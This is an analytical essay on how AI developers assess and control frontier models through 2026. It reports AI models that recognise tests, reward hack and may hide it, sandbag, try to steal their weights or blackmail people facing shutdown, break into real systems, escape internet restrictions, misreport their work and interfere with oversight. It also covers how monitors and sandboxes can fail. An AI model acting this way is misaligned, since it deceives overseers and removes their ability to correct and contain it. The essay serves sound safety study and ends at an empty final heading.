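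Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, ASL-4 security had to protect model weights from states, and Anthropic thought that a model able to dramatically accelerate AI research might need even more protection. But it left describing the safeguards to "a future update", promising only to do so before it trained or deployed a model that needed them.

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped such lists for future models because it found them "overly rigid". It now recommends an argument about each kind of attacker and leaves developers to choose the safeguards. This makes some sense, since a list written in 2023 could easily have required the wrong things of a model built in 2026. But outsiders can check whether a company has followed a list more easily than they can judge an argument, especially when the company has to keep parts of its security secret.

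Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It warned that the stronger safeguards in its earlier policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cited, as an example, RAND's judgement that reaching SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

The illustration is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic's new recommendations don't include SL5. For novel weapons and for automated AI research, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND's judgement about SL5 doesn't settle whether a company could reach SL4 alone. It is more relevant to the old policy, under which Anthropic expected that it might eventually need more than ASL-4. RAND's judgement also dates from 2024, though Anthropic's decision to fund ambitious security research suggests that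 the company didn't think the problem had been solved since then.

The recommendations are also in some tension with each other. For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends arguing that stealing the weights would not make even a team backed by a top-tier state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 security, on RAND's scale, may not stop such a state if it makes the theft a top priority. Anthropic partly addresses this by basing the required security on which attackers remain outside a credible international safety regime.

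Governments could give companies expertise and intelligence that they don't have. If states and companies agreed to common safety rules and everyone could trust the agreement, a developer would no longer need to treat the other participants as potential thieves. With fewer potential attackers to defend against, a level of security that is inadequate now might become enough.

Anthropic's tone changed considerably in nine months. In version 2.2 of its policy, from 2025, it said it believed that its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The table that followed included ASL-4, though Anthropic may have been thinking mainly of ASL-3, which it was about to put into use. In February 2026, it wrote that it had recognised from the beginning that one company would probably find stopping misuse by states difficult or impossible. Someone who had read only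 the 2025 policy could reasonably have been more optimistic.

Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but wrote that this "would undermine the intended spirit of the RSP". It instead kept the demanding goals as recommendations to the industry. Although this doesn't make the weights any harder to steal, it is better than a weak ASL-4 in one respect, because readers can see the gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it does. Anthropic has promised to discuss that gap in its Risk Reports.

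The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry is clearest for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more of the uses that could contribute to such weapons, but it recommends roughly SL4 to the industry. For automated AI research, it plans "moonshot" projects to look for unconventional ways of keeping out the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious employees. Anthropic later declared that it had reached the threshold for automated AI research. By the standard it recommended in February, it should then have been able to argue that thieves backed by a top-tier state wouldn't cause a catastrophe with its weights. It has promised the research projects, but it has promised to make that argument only when it has a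 clear lead over its competitors.

### OpenAI's first model at the Critical level

OpenAI defines its capability levels by the harm a model could make possible. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open up new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" the risks from a Critical model during development as well as before deployment, even if it never plans to release the model. Requiring this during development makes sense because thieves can steal an unreleased model, and it can cause harm during testing.

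OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test the rules for the Critical level. In cybersecurity, OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

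OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights and more monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) also mentions encrypting checkpoints, the copies of the model that a developer saves during training.

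OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. This implies that some work had been done under weaker controls when the model may already have been at the Critical level. That is hard to avoid because a developer usually measures an ability by testing a model that already has it. To protect a model throughout its development, OpenAI would have to predict its abilities and tighten security before tests confirmed them.

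OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, where it also wrote, "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". It began the release two days later, less than four weeks after it first said that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

The safeguards that OpenAI considered sufficient for Astra combined changes to the model with restrictions on its users. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated* reports that OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions. OpenAI also added further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, and planned to extend access for defensive use through a programme called Daybreak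 Blue.

Access rules matter a great deal in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask whether a piece of software has a flaw, so a filter can't tell them apart by subject alone. OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt honest users, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that this could happen even during work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the system may ask the user to review the flagged action. For customers who connect their own software to Astra, the task stops.

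Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes classifiers that read the model's internal activity for every fragment of text it processes, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power the model needs. OpenAI wants these classifiers to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. That may be quick enough to interrupt a long attack but could be too slow for a short one, so stopping short attacks may depend on the other safeguards that can stop a task immediately.

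OpenAI's conclusion about Astra is hard to test because "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify which attackers the safeguards should stop. It could mean amateurs or a foreign intelligence service, which would be much harder to stop. Constantin also reports that OpenAI said in mid-August that its Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that it was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the framework to justify releasing its most dangerous model so far. OpenAI had therefore cast doubt on the standard its safeguards met, though the safeguards may still have been adequate.

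The new monitoring was not in place for the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing in July. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's safeguards had therefore depended on a mistaken judgement that the model was too weak to need them. OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol.

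## Arguing that a model will not sabotage or deceive

A model, unlike a filter, might behave better because someone is testing it. This makes it harder to show that a model won't sabotage or deceive people than to show that it is weak or well guarded.

### When a model recognises a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a model recognised tests more often over an experimental OpenAI training run, with the rate rising from 2% to 20.6%. Models may recognise more tests than such figures suggest, because researchers can most easily count the cases in which a model mentions the test in its written reasoning.

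Tests would still be useful evidence if a model recognised a fifth of them. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests on a model with hidden aims, which always behaves well when it recognises a test and has a one in ten chance of misbehaving in each of the others. Its chance of passing all 100 depends on how many it recognises.

| Tests the model recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003 |
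| 20 | 0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0002 |
| 95 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 |

A model that recognises 20 of the tests would still almost certainly give itself away in the others, so a clean record remains strong evidence, but it is very weak evidence if the model recognises 95.

The problem is probably worse than this calculation suggests, because models don't recognise tests at random. Anthropic (2025) found that when Claude Opus 4 suspected a test, the clues were nearly always obvious, and the usual one was that the scenario let a language model take actions with implausibly high stakes. Tests of the most dangerous behaviour may therefore be the easiest to recognise.

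In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they could tamper with the evidence, and developers would have to consider whether "much of the key evidence is suspect". Anthropic expects to be able to make a strong argument about sabotage but does not guarantee this, because models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

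Models can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of hidden aims. But a model that can't tell a test from real use may do real harm that it would have avoided had it known.

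### Early admissions

In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected that ASL-4 models would need an "affirmative case", an argument that they would not strategically undermine safety measures or cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic didn't yet know how to make this argument, and wrote that it would depend on sufficient progress in training, testing and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings).

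Roger Grosse (2024) outlined three possible arguments in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, on Anthropic's alignment blog. One relied on interpretability, another on controlling what the model could do, and the third on analysing whether the model's training would have encouraged sabotage. Grosse presented all three as hypothetical examples that didn't represent official policy, and conceded that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

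About a year later, Anthropic attempted the argument for a model that people were already using. It made no significant use of interpretability then, although it has used more since.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. It covered actions by the model that could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, but not harm that people cause deliberately. Opus 4 was below the threshold at which Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case, so no decision depended on the result.

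In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) call affirmative cases of this kind "uncharted territory for the field". They avoided calling the report a safety case because it estimates the level of risk and does not argue that the risk is below a limit set in advance.

Anthropic made three main claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work.
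- On complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone told it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next, though it might still act badly in rare situations.

The first two claims support the third. If a model cannot fake good behaviour consistently across hundreds of varied tests, its good behaviour in those tests is probably genuine.

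Some of the evidence for the second claim came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a harmful side task while appearing to do only its main job. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made the model easy to catch. Anthropic cautioned that it was not highly confident it had drawn out the model's best performance.

For the third claim, Anthropic used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human interaction with Opus 4. In extreme invented scenarios, the model sometimes tried to steal its own weights or blackmail people who seemed about to shut it down. Anthropic was somewhat reassured by how openly it did this. If the model had also been making many well-hidden attempts, Anthropic would have expected to find some half-hidden ones, but it found only blatant ones. In an automated audit, Opus 4 showed clear signs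 of recognising the test in about 5% of conversations, and this didn't seem to change its behaviour much.

Anthropic then went through nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of future models or influencing decisions in a major government. It was least able to rule out a model leaking company secrets to harm its developer, which was also the route furthest from a catastrophe.

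Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The team couldn't agree on a probability because it didn't understand the routes to harm well enough. The conclusion also depended on several conditions, including the model's limited abilities, its lack of dangerous goals and Anthropic's monitoring, which was incomplete. Anthropic warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of these conditions no longer held.

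In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) later described six months of work that drew on information from hundreds of people. He said that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. That rules out a safety argument based on inability alone and helps explain why Anthropic needed so many partial reasons for its conclusion.

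Anthropic expected that models might fairly soon be able to subvert many of these tests deliberately. Before it published, late in the outside review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had already turned out to recognise tests in ways that worried the company. The pilot's conclusion didn't cover either model.

### METR's objections

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) supports Anthropic's rating but disputes part of the reasoning behind it. Its most important objection is that hiding a bad aim might not be a complex task. Through trial and error in training, a model could learn to recognise tests and keep quiet about its aims without writing down any thoughts about either. METR calls this "instinctual" reasoning. If Opus 4 could do it, the model's weakness at complex tasks would no longer show that its good behaviour was genuine.

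METR also described how a model might come to behave this way. Models sometimes reward hack, which means they get credit for a task without really doing it, for example by writing code that works only on the test cases. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 not to do this whenever it caught the model doing it, and this kind of training might teach a model to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up.

Anthropic replied that mentions of reward hacking in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as the hacks it found in the code. It argued that a model learning to hide its hacks would have stopped mentioning them faster than it stopped doing them. METR didn't think this was obvious. METR seems right, since nobody has observed enough models learning to hide their hacks to know what pattern to expect.

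The review also uncovered a mistake in one of Anthropic's key assumptions. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write such reasoning whatever it intends to do. Anthropic first told METR that Opus 4 had been under a negligible amount of this training pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It blamed the mistake on internal miscommunication.

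METR tried to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing staff who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic thought a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then use it less and give it less access. METR thought such a model might pretend anyway, to mislead researchers about how fast models were improving while it waited for a better opportunity. METR also complained that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. METR thought current systems might conceivably be able to do these things if there were no precautions.

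METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given no cause for alarm.

### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was also below the threshold that required an affirmative case, but said that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was "becoming increasingly difficult". It therefore wrote a sabotage report, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

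Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* again rates the risk as "very low but not negligible". This time, the company began with reasons to expect, even before testing Opus 4.6, that the model had no hidden aims. People had used Opus 4.5 widely without seeing signs of such aims, and Opus 4.6 was similar. Anthropic also thought its training gave a model little reason to seek power. To check this, it had Opus 4.5 score each training environment for how strongly it might encourage power-seeking. None of the environments it managed to score got more than 18 out of 100. Anthropic was relying on one Claude model's judgement of the training that produced the next, although it offered the scores only as support for its researchers' own view.

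Anthropic acknowledged that the argument from earlier models wouldn't work for every future model. It depends on the new model being similar to one that people have already used a lot, and not dramatically more capable.

#### Making the tests less obvious

Anthropic called models' ability to recognize when they are being tested "the biggest challenge we face in our alignment assessments". It ran most of its important tests both normally and while suppressing patterns of internal activity that might make the model think it was in a test. It also based scenarios on real work inside the company and discarded unrealistic messages.

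These are sensible measures, but the problem had probably grown since the pilot. Anthropic had seen little change in Opus 4's behaviour when the model recognised a test, but with Opus 4.6 it reported a "moderate effect", mainly on the model's willingness to go along with harmful requests. Anthropic concluded that, given its other evidence, including records of real use, the risk was manageable for now.

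#### How well the model could hide sabotage

Opus 4.6 succeeded at SHADE-Arena's hidden side tasks 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, more often than recent models had. Anthropic concluded that a similarly skilled model with a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught".

That depends on how often the model tries and whether one success is enough. If its attempts are independent, a model that tries five times has only a 0.18⁵ ≈ 0.0002 chance of succeeding unnoticed every time, but a 1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 0.63 chance of doing so at least once. Its failed attempts would often expose it, but some might look like ordinary mistakes. The test is therefore better evidence against a long campaign of sabotage than against a single damaging act. Anthropic had said in the pilot that its evidence gave less reassurance about one-off actions.

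Anthropic had "little confidence" that any frontier model's written reasoning gives a complete picture of how it thinks. It made the narrower claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't do sophisticated step-by-step planning without the plan appearing in the text. To test this, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, which would have destroyed any hidden code in the wording, and found that the model did just as well.

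One small exception was that Opus 4.6 did slightly better on some problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with meaningless filler such as "1 2 3". It must therefore have been doing useful work that the text didn't show. Anthropic considers this kind of thinking much weaker because the model can't build one step on another.

#### Practice on deliberately misaligned models

Researchers can test their auditing methods on models they have deliberately made to misbehave. In one of Anthropic's exercises, an automated auditor identified the problem behaviour in seven out of ten cases. One of the three it missed was a model that quietly underperformed at research, one of the kinds of sabotage Anthropic worries about most. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three sabotaging models and wrongly flagged neither of the two harmless ones, though nobody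 had trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing.

Only one major exercise involved extensive work to make the bad behaviour hard to find, and it used a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 3.5. METR had already criticised the pilot's version of this evidence because the auditors had looked for broad, common and easily triggered behaviours. Anthropic's later exercises only partly address this criticism.

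The argument was also weaker for misbehaviour that appears only in particular situations. Anthropic knew of no way to rule this out fully, and assumed that Opus 4.6 might have rare forms of it that nobody had found. It relied on monitoring and security to manage the remaining risk.

#### METR's second review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. According to the newsletter savvymonk, METR broadly agreed with the rating. Its main concern was that the model might recognise tests, and it also noted some misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR admitted that it was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without an incident.

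Neither METR nor Anthropic knew at the time that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in January 2026, before the release. This was one of the four cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic discovered it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

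The incident doesn't refute Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6, because the model appears to have been carrying out its assigned task. But the strength of a claim that nobody has seen warning signs depends on how thoroughly people looked for them. For this reason, METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents.

### From "very low" to "low"

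During the summer of 2026, Anthropic kept rating a risk as "very low" even though it thought the risk was growing. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gave that rating but described the risk as higher than for previous Sonnet models. On 24 July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning properties compared with Claude Fable 5, which was also rated "very low". thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the rating for Opus 5 was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

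In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". The report covered the position on 15 July, before the release of Opus 5, so the new rating wasn't a response to that model. It mainly concerned two models that Anthropic considered more capable, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, which SiliconANGLE reported on in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's "very low" rating for Opus 5 was therefore consistent with its "low" rating for its strongest models. In September, it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "low" as well.

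Anthropic also wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low" in August. So the change seems to reflect a judgement about how much doubt to allow for, at least as much as any particular discovery. Neither rating has a probability attached, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was.

By this time, the argument had grown from three claims to eight. The table paraphrases them and quotes Anthropic's stated confidence in them.

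| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong abilities to act covertly | "unlikely" |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | "low" |
| 3 | The models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed | "very unlikely" |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe misalignment that it has missed in particular situations | "low" |
| 5 | Anthropic would prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | "likely" |
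| 6 | Anthropic would prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | "somewhat likely" |
| 7 | Anthropic's analysis of the threats | "sufficient" |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | "low" |

Anthropic says its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the third claim is wrong and a model does have bad aims that it pursues everywhere.

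Anthropic supports the third claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each line alone supports "unlikely" at most. Together they could support "very unlikely", but they aren't fully independent. If several generations of models had learnt to behave well whenever they might be caught, both the tests and the experience with earlier models would be misleading.

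Anthropic acknowledges related limitations. Its models might be better than it believes at acting covertly or recognising tests. Their abilities and inclinations might also change suddenly as models get larger, and some misbehaviour that occurs only in particular situations might be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

The August report also describes lapses in Anthropic's own practice. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists several, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also again trained models in a way that put grading pressure on their reasoning. This lapse is the most damaging to a safety argument, because METR had raised the same problem a year earlier, and Anthropic had said then that it was moving away from such training so that it could rely more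 on what models write.

METR reviewed the August argument too, but with much less information than it had for the 2025 pilot. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight" and say that they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For the pilot, METR had also received written answers, internal documents and access to staff. Anthropic could have vetoed the new review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

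METR's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it was for the pilot, even though the models had become harder to assess. Jurkovic and colleagues took on the review before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

Anthropic described the risks in stronger terms in a securities filing of 26 October. According to IBTimes UK, it told investors that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and might miss subtle misbehaviour. It also disclosed that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems that evaluate or oversee them, and that some AI systems that assess other models had misbehaved. This is close to what Anthropic warned about in its policy in February, that AI systems might manipulate key evidence.

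### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its models lacked the capabilities needed to cause harm through deception, so it did not have to judge the models' aims. In its pilot, Anthropic also relied heavily on the model's limited capabilities, but it tried to assess the model's aims as well. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its Frontier Safety Framework that researchers are still working on the protections it would need once models can deceive people effectively.

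OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, which weakens one of the main ways of checking a model's intentions. In its case for Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that written reasoning leaves things out but argued that any elaborate plan would show up in it. That argument is weaker when a model's reasoning is harder to follow. OpenAI's newer monitors, which read a model's internal activity, might make up for some of the loss. They would have to do so reliably, because OpenAI said in November, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, that it couldn't fully rely on alignment.

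## OpenAI's plan to require safety cases before training

Developers have mostly argued for the safety of models they were about to release. In 2026, OpenAI's models caused trouble while the company was still training and testing them, so an argument made just before release would have come too late. In September, OpenAI therefore published a plan to document the safety of a training run before letting the run continue.

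### From the July attack to the September pause

OpenAI made its first changes after the attack on Hugging Face in July. In August, it announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until the 28th. On 14 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company now made explicit safety assessments before any training run that it expected to make its models much more capable. According to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*, he explained that AI companies had designed their older safety policies when they worried mainly about releasing a finished model. On 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

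Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, after an agent got past its internet restrictions during training. It also dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for dropping it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

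GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence against relying on the good record of earlier models, as Anthropic partly did for Claude Opus 4.6. It behaved worse in tests than GPT-6 Astra, the model it was intended to succeed, which OpenAI had begun releasing less than a month before. However, the tests caught the problem before the model reached customers.

### What the documentation would cover

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A model can do damage during such training because it is already taking actions, often with software tools.

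OpenAI would like the documentation to amount to a safety case, but it calls safety cases "an aspirational north star", so it wants to require the documentation now and work towards the full argument. A team could describe all its precautions without convincing a sceptical reviewer that they are enough. Even so, the plan covers more models than *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which required safeguards during development only for Critical models.

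The guidelines have three technical parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜 summarises them in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Alignment training is meant to avoid teaching the model bad habits. Badly designed tasks can teach it to reward hack, so OpenAI wants AI agents to find and repair them, and people to check the data as well. OpenAI would also adjust the graders, usually programs that score the model's attempts, to penalise cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI wants to track how often models recognise tests and set blocking thresholds for that rate. Such thresholds could miss tests that a model recognises without mentioning it.

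OpenAI also wants to stop automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. This would avoid the kind of training pressure that METR found at Anthropic in its review of Claude Opus 4.

To contain its models, OpenAI wants to strengthen the sandboxes, the isolated environments where models work, and the research systems that run them. Red teams would attack these defences using checkpoints from frontier runs, after analysing whether the exercise was safe. They would also test every service that a model could touch during training. OpenAI would keep tamper-proof records of its agents' actions. Such records can matter long after the event, as they did when Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had carried out a break-in in January.

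The monitoring must have high recall, meaning it misses few cases of bad behaviour. High recall usually comes with many false alarms. Suppose agents complete a million tasks and misbehave in ten of them. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad cases and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would raise about 1,010 alerts, of which only nine or ten would be real. Staff who have dismissed a hundred false alarms may be slow to look at the next alert.

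OpenAI plans to set a deadline for responding to high-priority alerts. If nobody acknowledges an alert in time, the affected run pauses automatically. This helps when everyone overlooks an alert, but not when someone acknowledges it and wrongly decides that it is harmless. The monitors would look for known types of misbehaviour, so they might miss a new type. Outside investigators have already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

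### Who could stop a run

Once a team has made its case for a training run, another staff member would write a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk. The team would have to respond. This seems a good rule, because people who have spent months preparing a run have an incentive to find the case for it convincing.

The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that the leaders in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this would count in their performance reviews.

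The three vetoes may be less independent than they look. In July, OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). If the head of safety answers to someone who is also responsible for research progress, both may feel the same pressure to approve a run. thezvi would like to give vetoes to the board and technical staff too, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all.

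OpenAI would also share its safety cases with internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, and give auditors enough access to check the claims. If someone found a problem that might invalidate a case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would immediately begin a procedure for pausing every training run that relied on that case. It also wants to be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model, for instance to generate training data or grade another model, so that it can undo the effects.

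After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments to find the cause. They might remove one part of the training to see whether the bad behaviour disappears, or run the model many times from the same point to see how often it recurs. OpenAI would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publish its findings and planned improvements after the investigation.

thezvi would also count it as an incident when a model tries to misbehave and the safeguards stop it, or when it intends to and then gives up. That seems right, because a failed attempt is nearly as good evidence of a model's aims as a successful one. If OpenAI counted only successes, a strong sandbox could make a badly behaved model look well behaved.

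### What the guidelines leave out

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express points out, and not use of a model inside the company or by customers. This is a large omission because a safety case for training might depend on a sandbox with no internet connection, and that argument no longer applies once employees start using the model for work.

Neither 卜's summary nor thezvi's outline of the guidelines mentions a numerical limit on risk. Without one, each reviewer has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and a standard that sounds strict for one run may be much less so over a year. Suppose reviewers approve 20 runs and are rightly 99% confident in the case for each. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one case is wrong is

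1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or nearly one in five. A company that trains models all the time therefore needs a limit for the whole programme as well as for each run.

thezvi also worries about what he calls "the enumeration pattern", by which he seems to mean listing the risks one can think of and dealing with each in turn. A more capable model might find a route that isn't on the list. He thinks the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully carried them out. But he doesn't think that even all of them together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

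### Does complexity excuse a weaker argument?

OpenAI warns that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". This warning has some merit. Engineers can measure how often a type of pump fails and use that figure for the next reactor that has one, but tests of one AI model are a poorer guide to the next, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

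A model's complexity doesn't lower the standard that its safety case has to meet. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) want to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, and their definition requires the argument to be "defensible". By this definition, if a model is too unpredictable for its developer to defend the claim that it is safe in a given context, the developer has no safety case for that context, rather than a less rigorous one.

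The developer can still choose a narrower context. Even if it can't defend the claim that a model is safe with internet access, it might be able to defend the claim that the model can't reach the internet from a particular sandbox. Feakins and colleagues write about deployment, while OpenAI's guidelines concern training, but the same reasoning seems to apply because a model that uses tools during training is already operating in a context that someone chose.

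Much of what OpenAI wants to document, such as unalterable records, alert deadlines and people on call, is ordinary engineering and management rather than anything emergent, and other industries have long experience with it. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and has since left the company, wrote in The Atlantic that frontier labs should "run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He wants layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake doesn't lead to a disaster.

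The July attack supports Robinson's argument, because OpenAI had left the model unmonitored after underestimating what it could do. However, he also calls for "new science" to keep autonomous systems under control, so he doesn't think better procedures will be enough. OpenAI responded that it doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training when it needs to slow down.

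Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is even less optimistic about safety cases than OpenAI. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of causing serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might take the same risks "with a stamp of approval".

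Westover criticises a different scheme, in which outside auditors can halt a company's development if its case for deploying a model doesn't convince them. OpenAI's plan applies during training, so it partly avoids his objection that blocking deployments may slow companies down too late. But it is more vulnerable to his objection about pressure, because OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes. His doubts also seem better founded for claims about a model's aims than for claims about containment, where a red team can at least show that a sandbox leaks.

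Westover would rather slow development now, while researchers work out how to assess the risks. One of his suggestions is to ban the use of AI models for AI research until they are six months old.

### From guidelines to practice

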